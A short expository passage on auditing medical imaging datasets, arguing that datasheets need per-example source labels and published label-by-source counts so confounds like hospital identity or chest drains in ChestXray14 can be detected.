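But an audit needs more than a datasheet usually contains. If a datasheet names the four hospitals that supplied the scans, a reader can suspect that a model might learn to recognize the hospital, but a program can check for this only if each scan is labeled with its hospital. A datasheet also omits anything its writers never noticed, such as the chest drains in ChestXray14. This is one reason Oakden-Rayner wants dataset creators to inspect their images and publish the results.

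Creators who have recorded an attribute for every example can also publish how often each of its values occurs with each label. For AMPLIFAI, a table of the four collections against the seven categories and "no lesion" would contain 32 counts, and readers could see at a glance whether the hospital predicts the diagnosis.
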